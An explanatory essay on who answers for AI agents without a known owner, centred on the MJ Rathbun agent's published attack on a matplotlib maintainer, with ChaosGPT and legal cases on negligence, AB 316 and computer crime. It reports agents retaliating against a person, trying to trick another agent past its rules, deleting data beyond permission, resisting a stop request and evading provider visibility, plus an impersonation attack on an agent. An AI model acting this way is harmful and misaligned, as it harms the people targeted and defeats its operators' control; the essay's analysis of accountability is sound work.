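# Who answers for an AI agent that nobody owns: responsibility, tracing and evidence of control

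## What it means for an AI agent to have no owner

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting, paying or running code, over many steps. Most agents work for a person or company that anyone can name. Others post, trade and send email in public while the person who started them either stays anonymous or disclaims control, saying that the agent acts on its own. Writers on the subject call these agents ownerless, but they use the word loosely, and usually no court has considered whether anyone legally owns the agent.

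Two roles come up in nearly every case. The releaser is the person or group that first set the agent running in public. The operator is whoever now holds the accounts, keys or machine that can be used to instruct or stop the agent. One person is often both, but an operator can sell the machine, lose the password or die without changing who released the agent.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is made of parts that different people control, though from outside it looks like a single thing with a name and a profile picture. ColonistOne is a useful example because its operator talks about it freely. In the Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* (2026), Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, described putting the agent to work in February 2026, marketing a social media site for AI agents. The language model, which produces the text and picks the next action, is Claude Opus.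 Anthropic, the model provider, sells access to it, and Parnell remarked that Anthropic could stop doing so. The agent framework, the software that connects a model to tools, memory and a schedule, is Claude Code. The agent's memory files are on Parnell's own disk drive. He gave it an email address and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and he pays about $80 to $100 a month to run it.

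Agents that trade may also need a wallet, which is a cryptographic key, or set of keys, that controls funds on a blockchain, a shared ledger of payments. Anyone who has the key can spend the funds. Someone other than the operator can supply the money. Strangers sent cryptocurrency to Truth Terminal, a chatbot account that became famous in 2024. According to Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, another agent emailed the Oxford researcher Toby Ord to ask him to pay to keep it running.

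| Part | Who normally controls it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The model provider, unless the operator runs a downloaded model himself | The provider's log of calls, tied to a customer account |
| Agent framework | Its developers write it; the operator installs and configures it | Settings, instructions, memory notes, conversation history |
| Host machine | The operator, at home or on a rented server | Files on disk; for a rented server, the hosting company's billing and login records |
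| Accounts | The operator, or the agent using passwords he supplied; the platform can suspend them | Sign-up details, login addresses, the posts themselves |
| Wallet | Whoever holds the key | Payments on the blockchain, usually under addresses and without names |
| Source of funds | The operator, a customer or a donor | Card, bank or cryptocurrency-exchange records |

But different parties hold these records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party can see. It assumes that a model provider records the input, output, time, session and account of every call and keeps these records for a limited time. The provider does not see what the agent then does in the world. The victim does, but does not see the calls. The paper argues that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans, since they use many of the same accounts and networks. Investigators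 lack a way to link the provider's records to what the victim saw.

Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected. Both were technology companies that could investigate for themselves, which most victims cannot do. When an operator runs the model on his own hardware, there is no provider's log, so the method that Chocron and colleagues propose does not apply.

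The host machine can hold more information than any outside party does. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework that runs on the user's computer. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found that a badly configured installation let outsiders read every credential the agent used, along with months of private messages. He was warning about theft, but his finding also indicates how much an investigator with lawful access to the machine could learn.

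Control of an agent can also depend on access to the machine it runs on. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, messaged OpenClaw to stop while it was deleting her email in bulk. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She was the operator throughout, but for a few minutes she could not control the agent.

### How an agent comes to look ownerless

In the simplest case, an agent has no known owner because the person who released it never gave a name. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a software maintainer's account of an attack by MJ Rathbun, an agent "of unknown ownership". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the operator had rotated between model providers so that no single one could see everything the agent did. Even if readers can't identify the releaser,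 a company may still have that person's card number and login address on file.

In other cases the owner is known but says that the agent did it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that an owner may escape liability by arguing that he neither directly controlled nor foresaw the agent's particular decisions. ColonistOne shows how easily such an argument could arise. Between June and September 2026 it sent 2,150 emails to journalists and academics, asking whether it had discovered anything new in their fields. Some recipients got angry, and some told it not to write again. Parnell, who does not deny that he runs the agent, called the emailing unexpected and said he had not stopped it because he wanted to give the agent "creative autonomy". A less candid operator could give much the same explanation as a defence against liability.

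People may also have a financial reason to disown an agent. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that people will program an AI to serve them, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. Cowen also suggests that when one agent creates another without instructions to do so, nobody owns the new agent. Fagan disagrees, arguing that every chain of such creations begins with a human. Where the original owner is known, he argues, the law already has a suitable rule in accession, the doctrine that the owner of a cow also owns its calf.

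A releaser can also actually give up control. He can hand the passwords to somebody else, destroy the only copy, or lock the keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs code and holds secrets and is designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing them. An outsider can in principle verify this, unlike a bare disclaimer. But if the agent uses a hosted model and a rented server, the model provider can still close the account and the hosting company can still switch off the machine. Giving up control also doesn't change the fact that somebody decided to release the agent.

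Finally, it may be impossible to find anyone to answer for an agent. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies, until it causes some harm. To Fagan, an agent that its maker has carelessly lost is like a pet without a tag. Someone who releases an agent can also hide deliberately behind a chain of shell companies. American corporations must have human directors, but the rules for limited liability companies are looser. Under the uniform act on these companies, one that has lost its last member can continue for 90 days, and Fagan considers it uncertain whether the law would then force it to close.

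Anonymous releasers already exist, so they deserve more weight today than the self-funding orphan, which is a thought experiment by Leibo and colleagues. Leibo and colleagues expect cases with no identifiable owner to become increasingly common, but they give no count. Fagan concedes that untraceable ownership is not yet a significant problem, because owners typically identify themselves and take the profits.

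### Who is behind it, who must answer, who directed the act

When an agent does harm, asking whose it is combines three questions that need separate answers. Attribution concerns which account, and then which person, is behind the agent's act, and it is established from records. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the harm, morally or legally, and it depends on duties and rules as well as facts. Direction concerns who told the agent to perform that particular act, approved it or knowingly allowed it. The evidence for direction is mostly in messages, settings and logs, if anyone kept them.

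Suppose Ana works for a small travel agency. At her employer's request, she sets up an agent to answer customers and post on the agency's public page. It runs on her own laptop and uses her own account with a model provider. One evening Carl, who has a grudge against a local hotel, writes to the agent posing as Ana's manager and tells it to announce that the hotel has bedbugs, which it does. Anyone who traces the model calls will arrive at Ana. The hotel's lawyer would probably pursue the agency, since employers are ordinarily responsible for what their staff do in the course of their work. But Carl directed the post, and neither Ana nor the agency has ever met him.

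If Carl were not involved and the agent made up the bedbugs while trying to win a booking, the calls would still lead to Ana and the agency would still be the likely defendant, but nobody would have directed the post. An investigation could find that nobody directed an act, but that would not mean the agent had no owner.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case close to the first version of the story. An agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The paper names several parties who might be at fault, including the person who made the request and the owner, who had set no access controls, but it does not try to decide between them.

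Even careful writers blur the questions of who deployed an agent and who is responsible for it. Chocron and colleagues define attribution as determining "the operator responsible for deploying the agent", although their method finds an account. "Responsible" here can only mean that the operator deployed the agent. They are clearer when they separate harm that an operator intended from harm that he did not, and add that this distinction leaves open whether he ultimately bears responsibility.

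### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT, the first well-known agent of this kind, accomplished almost nothing. Somebody anonymously posted a video of it in April 2023. It was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a new open-source agent framework, and ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. The maker gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and the goals of destroying humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos, manipulating people and attaining immortality. The maker also chose continuous mode, in which Auto-GPT acts without asking for approval at each step. The framework's developers advised against using this mode. The LessWrong post *auto gpt open sourced disaster* reproduces their warning that the program might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise.

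Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, a report from the same week, described the result. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It started a second GPT-3.5 agent to do further research. When that agent replied that it was concerned only with peace, ChaosGPT planned to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to Google. It also tweeted that human beings were among the most destructive creatures in existence and had to be eliminated. Vice reported that its total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

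Both outlets called the program autonomous. Judging from the video, no person chose the searches or wrote the tweets, though the maker chose what to film and post. Calling the program autonomous did not settle who was responsible for it. Auto-GPT's developer, who goes by Significant Gravitas, explained in the instructions that it required an OpenAI key and that using it incurred charges. The program's calls to OpenAI therefore ran on somebody's account, and OpenAI could probably have identified that account even if the public could not.

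In the same instructions, Significant Gravitas advertised a model "running fully autonomously" and told users that they were "solely responsible" for what they did with it. Such a disclaimer can divide the risk between a developer and a user who accepts the terms, but it does not bind strangers the agent harms, because they never agreed to those terms. Neither tweet gave anyone reason to test this. The maker may not have directed the agent to post either tweet, but someone who asks an agent to destroy humanity and waives approval of each step has at least knowingly allowed steps of that general kind.

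Agents have become far more capable since then, but the argument has changed little. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science in *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* (2026) that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people left in their instructions. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told the same outlet that she did not think a company could avoid responsibility simply by saying the AI had acted on its own. This is a lawyer's opinion, not a ruling, and criminal charges are harder to apply in such cases because they commonly depend on what a person knew or intended.

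## The MJ Rathbun case: an attack by an agent nobody claimed

In February 2026 the agent MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had turned down code the agent submitted to the library. For nearly a week nobody admitted to running the agent. Then its operator came forward anonymously and claimed to have had almost nothing to do with the article. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside a test. Most of the public evidence comes from his own investigation.

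### The rejected code and the article

The agent's GitHub account dates from 31 January 2026, according to the Longterm Wiki. On 10 February the agent opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer can accept or refuse. It proposed a small change, swapping one function for a faster equivalent. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent's first post about the change, dryly describes how it began by mechanically replacing all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated checks failed almost at once because the replacement did not work on every kind of array. The agent then limited the change to three places where the swap was safe, and measured a fall in running time there from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%.

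Shambaugh closed the request because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue", which they were keeping for human newcomers. He explained on The Shamblog that he had found the improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up than coding it would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would have refused the change from anyone.

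According to the agent's own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), it went from submitting the code to a public fight in two hours. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past work on matplotlib. It found at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had accepted, including one with a 25% gain, and accused him of hypocrisy by comparing that with the 36% gain from its own code. It wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping, published it on its own website and posted a link under the closed request. The first link was broken, so it deleted the comment and tried again. The lessons it recorded in the log include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It also planned to watch for Shambaugh's response and document future incidents.

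Shambaugh calls the article defamatory, though no court has. He also found plain factual errors in it. The article still persuaded people. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full GitHub discussion. The agent soon posted an apology, but the article stayed up and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

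### Days without a claimant

Shambaugh asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. Since anyone could claim to run an agent that was in the news, he asked the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have tied the message to the accounts without revealing a name.

At first nobody took up the offer. A reporter for 404 Media wrote to Shambaugh and to an email address that seemed to belong to the agent's GitHub account, but got no reply from either. The reporter concluded in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that nobody could tell from the information online whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one.

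The mishap in that headline happened at Ars Technica, a technology news site that had covered Shambaugh's case using quotations an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew who was responsible, and more than 1,300 comments followed. Shambaugh argued on The Shamblog that this is how reputation is supposed to keep people honest, and that it could not work on an agent with no known person behind it.

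Meanwhile the agent was still posting. In one comment it wrote that the operator had told it to stop wasting tokens on arguments with maintainers only after the matplotlib incident, and so bore less of the blame than someone who had urged restraint beforehand. It also asked what an operator could do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note", though an operator can switch an agent off. Shambaugh put little weight on the comment, because the agent also named itself as the one who had deployed it and given it this guidance. Still, the comment was an early hint that somebody might be reading and replying.

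### The operator's message and the shutdown

Six days after the article appeared, the operator posted a statement on the agent's blog. They wrote that they had set up Rathbun to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had thought of it as "a kind of social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the operator's own files, and had its own accounts. The operator also described rotating between models from several providers.

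The operator described very light supervision, in passages that The Shamblog reproduces. They had told the agent to schedule its own routine of checking for mentions, looking for projects, proposing changes and answering comments. They had also told it to blog frequently, so that they could read about its work there instead of dealing with messages. Their own messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" or "any blog updates?" When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to the article, they wrote "you should act more professional".

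The operator denied ordering an attack on Shambaugh and denied reading the article before it was published. Between these denials, the statement as Shambaugh reproduces it says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is presumably a slip for "did not", which fits the context, but nobody can check the operator's account.

The apology, as quoted by The Decoder, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize". Shambaugh had by then described the harm in public at some length. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a post on the security company Sysdig's community site, interprets the statement as "it wasn't me" from someone who had let an agent run unsupervised.

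The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author very likely had access to the agent's accounts. This helps with attribution about as much as Shambaugh's key would have, but it doesn't confirm what the author wrote about the night of the article.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. The agent published a final post about its own configuration, and its GitHub account announced that it was ceasing operations. The operator did not give a name in the statement. Shambaugh found a few clues to the person's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid starting a witch hunt.

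Later accounts add little about who the operator was. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the case on 12 February. As of October 2026, his post had one update, which said that the anonymous operator had contacted Shambaugh. In the middle of the year, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, in the magazine Actuarial Review, supposed that if agents began sitting actuarial exams, the profession would quickly identify and discipline their creators. But the actuarial profession knows who its members are because they qualify through years of exams, while the matplotlib maintainers had only a GitHub username.

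### What the forensic evidence supports

Before anyone claimed the agent, Shambaugh asked for help analysing its activity. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract the activity data from GitHub, and Shambaugh used his instructions to build a fuller record. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, in one continuous 59-hour block from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared about 8 hours into that block, which also included the original code request and the apology.

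One person could hardly have kept this up by hand. The agent also researched Shambaugh and wrote back-to-back posts of around 1,000 words faster than a human could have. The record is therefore strong evidence that software did the work, but much weaker evidence about whether a person directed it, since an operator could have sent the agent one sentence during those 59 hours and the public record would look the same. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but because much of it was replies to other people, he thought the plot mostly showed when American users were awake.

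It is also reasonable to conclude from the writing that the operator's statement and the article had different authors. The agent's posts have familiar marks of machine text, such as frequent dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions and lists under headers. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a distinct voice, and it often digresses. It also uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences don't show whether the author of the statement ordered the article.

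The most revealing item is a file named SOUL.md. OpenClaw gives every agent a file like this, which describes the agent's character in ordinary English. The agent reads it at the start of each session and is allowed to rewrite it. The default version opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Rathbun's opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It also contains instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not stand down when right. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" begins with "Don't be an asshole."

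Shambaugh found it remarkable how ordinary the file was. It contains none of the usual tricks for getting a model past its safety training. The blogger Theahura, whom he quotes, called it "a very tame configuration" and noted that nobody had told the agent to be malicious.

It is unclear who wrote the file. The misspelt lines look human, but many others match the style of a language model. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added or changed. The operator also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had absorbed some of what it read there. But the file also contains an instruction to tell the user about any change to it. If the agent followed it, the operator should have heard about the new lines.

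A dated history of the file could have shown which lines were there at the start. Shambaugh had asked for one, but the operator released only the text. The agent's last post contained the same text without the final few lines, and Shambaugh treats the match as support for the operator's account. The match deserves little weight, because both copies appeared on a blog that the operator could write to.

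### Shambaugh's odds

Based on this evidence, Shambaugh estimated the probabilities of three explanations. He gave 75% to the agent writing and publishing the article autonomously, without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gave 20% to the operator ordering the article, or expecting it and approving it. He gave 5% to a human posing as an AI, who either wrote the article personally or manually prompted a chatbot to write it.

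He supports the first explanation with the activity record, the speed and the style, as well as the agent's earlier blog posts and its established ability to use GitHub's command line. He adds several points about motive. Nobody had much reason to expect the article to go viral. The agent apologised and attacked no one else, which would be odd if a troll were using it. The article stayed up after the apology, as he would expect if no operator was paying attention. The operator also eventually came forward.

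He divides this first explanation into two variants, without giving separate odds. In one, the operator wrote the combative SOUL.md more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of negligence or apathy, even if nobody intended it. The misspellings support this, as does the operator's obvious interest in playing down their own part. In the other, the file changed gradually as the agent kept editing it, influenced by the starting text and by what the agent encountered online. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some lines, the agent wrote others, and the operator kept "a loose eye" on the result.

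One argument for a directed attack is that the operator is anonymous, so the statement and the file could be inventions. Outsiders have logs only of the agent's actions on GitHub. The operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours and publish on the blog. They might have made a directed attack look autonomous for attention, out of ideology or for fun. They waited six days to speak, which does not suggest an accident they regretted. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency token named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading widely, though Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably responsible.

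He has less evidence that a human was posing as an agent. He points out that nothing like this had happened before, and that an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He notes that the figure may include people who prompted real agents, in which case it would support the second explanation instead.

These are one well-informed victim's estimates, and they aren't based on a calculation. The 5% is easy to accept given the activity record, but the split between 75% and 20% is much less well supported. Part of the evidence for autonomy is the operator's own word, and most of the independent evidence, such as the speed and the prose style, would look the same if the operator had typed a short instruction. Willison made this objection on the second day, before there was any statement. He thought an OpenClaw agent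 might well do such a thing unprompted, but pointed out that prompting one to do it is trivial. The main remaining evidence for autonomy is the lack of an obvious motive, and people have harassed strangers online for very little reason. In the heading of the AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026), the agent "allegedly" published the post, and an outsider can't safely claim much more than that.

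Shambaugh thinks exactly how the attack came about matters less than people suppose. Either someone can now order personal attacks easily and with little risk of discovery, or an agent can produce them from an innocuous starting point, and he considers both bad. He is probably right as far as the next target is concerned, but the difference matters a great deal for judging this operator, because ordering an attack on a named person is worse than failing to foresee one.

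### Six more days

Whatever the odds, the operator could have stopped the agent on the day of the article but let it run for six more days, and gave no reason in the statement. During that time the agent reported the angry reaction, and the operator replied with advice about professionalism. The operator had also asked for the blog in order to follow what the agent was doing, so the article went up in the one place they had arranged to look. Shambaugh guesses that the operator saw the story spread and was too interested in the experiment to end it.

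So perhaps nobody directed the article when the agent published it on 11 February. But once the operator knew about it, they were at least knowingly allowing it to stay online, and allowing the same agent, with the same access, to keep approaching other projects. The operator had been careful to limit their own exposure by using a sealed-off machine and separate accounts. For maintainers, the statement suggested that at worst they could close the request and block the account, but the agent had published the article in response to Shambaugh closing its request.

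## Whether a releaser who disclaims control is still responsible

The operator of MJ Rathbun denied ordering the article about Shambaugh or reading it before it was published. If both denials are true, the operator did not direct the agent to perform that act, but may still have to answer for the harm. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether it is fair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does. Courts have dealt for much longer with people whose programs, animals or employees did something those people never wanted.

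### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument for excusing the releaser comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which describes machines that nobody controls well enough to answer for. The paper assumes that a person is responsible only for what he controls, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. An operator who follows an ordinary machine's manual can predict what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

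A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns the building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had altered its own settings in use. The mistake was not a defect in the usual sense either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Software agents also act where their makers can't see them, so a maker may learn of a fault long afterwards. Matthias concludes that blaming anyone in such cases would be unjust. He also thinks society will not give up these machines, so it must find another way to deal with the harm. It already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that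 are nobody's fault.

The usual reply is that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he chose to drink knowing he would drive. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose idea of control Matthias uses, accept this kind of tracing. Likewise, somebody freely chose to release the agent and decided what it could do and how closely to watch it, even if nobody controlled it while it was writing.

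Matthias nearly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He sets this aside as a different matter and adds that there might have been no safer system to sell. That may be true of lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but it is much less convincing for an agent released as an experiment, because the releaser could have chosen not to release it.

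The philosopher Manuel Vargas pointed out in 2005 that tracing works only if the person could have foreseen, when he made the earlier choice, roughly where it would lead. Vargas's example is a manager who is cruel to the employees he dismisses. The manager became that way through choices he made at fifteen, when he had no idea that he would ever dismiss anyone.

Suppose two people release the same agent to fix bugs in scientific software. Priya lets it propose code but requires her approval for every public post. She reads its log each evening and has checked that she can stop it. An attacker then exploits an unknown flaw in the framework and uses the agent to insult a maintainer. Tom lets his agent publish anything and tells it not to ask him about anything. When he checks on it a week later, he finds that it has also insulted a maintainer.

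By Matthias's argument, Tom and Priya are both excused, since neither predicted or controlled what the agent wrote. This is hard to accept for Tom, who lost control through his own instructions, not through anything the agent learned, and could have regained it by reading the blog. Tracing distinguishes between the two, because a hostile post was a foreseeable result of Tom's choices but hardly of Priya's. A responsibility gap therefore remains, but it is much narrower than Matthias supposed and mainly involves careful people. Even Priya would have reason to take the post down, explain how it happened and apologise, as a dog owner would if a lead in good condition snapped.

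A releaser who destroys the only password, so that nobody can stop the agent, is a more extreme version of Tom. The releaser can truthfully say that he had no control on the day of the harm, but he gave it up deliberately and took it away from everyone else who might have needed it.

### Negligence and the worthless disclaimer

Matthias deals with moral and legal responsibility together, though a court can order someone to pay without judging them morally at fault. A stranger harmed by a careless releaser's agent would most naturally sue for negligence. California's negligence rule, quoted in an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. The claimant must establish a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and a foreseeable kind of harm.

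Someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes reasonable care to the people it endangers, including strangers. This rule applies fairly easily to releasing an agent that can operate machinery or delete other people's files. Courts are more cautious when the claimant has lost only money or suffered only distress, and often require a special relationship between the parties before they find a duty. They mostly leave damage to reputation to defamation law, which has its own requirements.

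Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that reading an agent's posts before they go out would cost its operator $10 worth of time a week. Suppose also that without this check the agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each week of causing a loss of $50,000, which the check would prevent. The expected loss is $50 a week, so the operator who skips the check is negligent. Nobody has reliable figures for real agents, and juries rarely do the multiplication. Still, the formula explains why an operator is in trouble if a cheap precaution was available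 and he could not be bothered with it.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. An operator who ignored the log is not liable if reading it would have made no difference. The harm must also come from the risk that made the conduct careless. Interference by an outsider can relieve the operator of liability, but usually not if a careful operator would have guarded against it. The travel agency whose agent took orders from Carl, a stranger posing as a manager, would struggle to argue that his message was unforeseeable if anyone could write to the agent and claim to be in charge.

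Negligence law differs most from Matthias on foreseeability. He excuses the manufacturer because it could not predict the particular error. A court asks only whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable, so the operator need not have imagined the victim or the exact words. After the publicity that Shambaugh's case received, an operator who gives an agent a blog and a combative character can hardly claim that a personal attack was unforeseeable. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay (2026) argue similarly in *The Phantom Agent* that the more evidence test results provide of how agents behave, the less believable it becomes that the person deploying one was unaware of the risk.

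A disclaimer does not change the releaser's responsibility to a stranger, who never agreed to it. If the agent's profile describes it as autonomous and unsupervised, that may even help the claimant, because it is evidence that the releaser knew nobody was watching the agent.

### AB 316 and Air Canada's chatbot

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that is alleged to have harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law). The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts.

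Defendants can still raise every other defence and present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also argue that other people or companies were at fault, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*. An operator can therefore argue that the loss had another cause, that a hacker had taken over the agent, or that the model provider sold an unsafe model.

The operator can also still argue that he could not have foreseen what the agent did. This is uncomfortably close to the forbidden defence that "the agent did it by itself", which, if allowed, could end the case before anyone examined his conduct. But if he pleads that the harm was unforeseeable, he opens his conduct to examination, because the claimant can reply with evidence of what he instructed, what he knew and what he checked.

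Under AB 316, a claimant must still prove negligence or some other civil wrong, and the statute does not apply to criminal charges. Someone who released an agent and then abandoned it has probably "used" AI under the statute, since releasing the agent was a use, but no reported decision appears to address this.

Air Canada made a version of this argument in 2024 before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives,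 including a chatbot.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission, because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

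Lawyers often cite the case, though it is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. It was also easier than Rathbun's case, because Air Canada never denied that the chatbot was its own, and an airline clearly owes a duty to a customer who relies on its website. An operator who has no customers could accept all of Rivers's decision and still dispute that he owed the victim a duty.

### Computer crime: Morris, intent and Amazon v. Perplexity

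Criminal charges are harder to bring, because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. One of the first important cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American statute on hacking, involved a program that spread further than its author intended.

The Second Circuit's appeals opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991) describes how Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, wrote a worm to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris tried to make his unobtrusive by having it check whether each computer already had a copy and normally move on if it did. He worried that programmers would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would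 check. In November 1988 he released it from a computer at MIT, to disguise its origin, and machines across the country began to crash. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris, and the judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the unauthorized access. The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes loss. The court noted that the 1984 version had stated the required mental state twice, once for the access and once for the damage, and that Congress had dropped the repetition in 1986. It concluded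 that the intent requirement applied only to the access, and upheld the conviction.

Morris was convicted even though he meant no damage. But the conviction did depend on his having meant the worm to enter computers on which he had no account.

Congress has since divided the clause into three offences, which GovInfo reproduces. The first covers a person who knowingly transmits code and intentionally causes damage. The second covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. The third covers the same kind of access when it causes damage and loss, and requires no particular state of mind about the damage. Someone who did today what Morris did would probably fall under the second or third.

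An operator whose agent breaks into a computer unasked is in a different position, because both of those offences require that he intended the access. According to a Senate report quoted by the Second Circuit, Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" entry. An operator who told an agent to fix bugs, and had no idea it would start guessing passwords, probably lacks the necessary intent. One who told it to get the data by whatever means looks much more like Morris. In cases between these two, prosecutors might argue wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge. Gervais and Nay think courts could apply it to people who decline to test an opaque system when testing is practicable. Failing to test out of laziness would not be enough, since the defendant must normally have believed the fact was highly probable. No court appears to have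 ruled on an operator in this position.

It also matters who counts as accessing a website when an agent uses it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for the user. According to a law firm's account, Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial.

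The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside because Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA. Only the browser on the user's machine communicated with Amazon's servers; Perplexity's servers did not. In the court's view, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, rather than Perplexity accessing them through the assistant. The assistant could not be the one accessing them because the statute concerns access by a person, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

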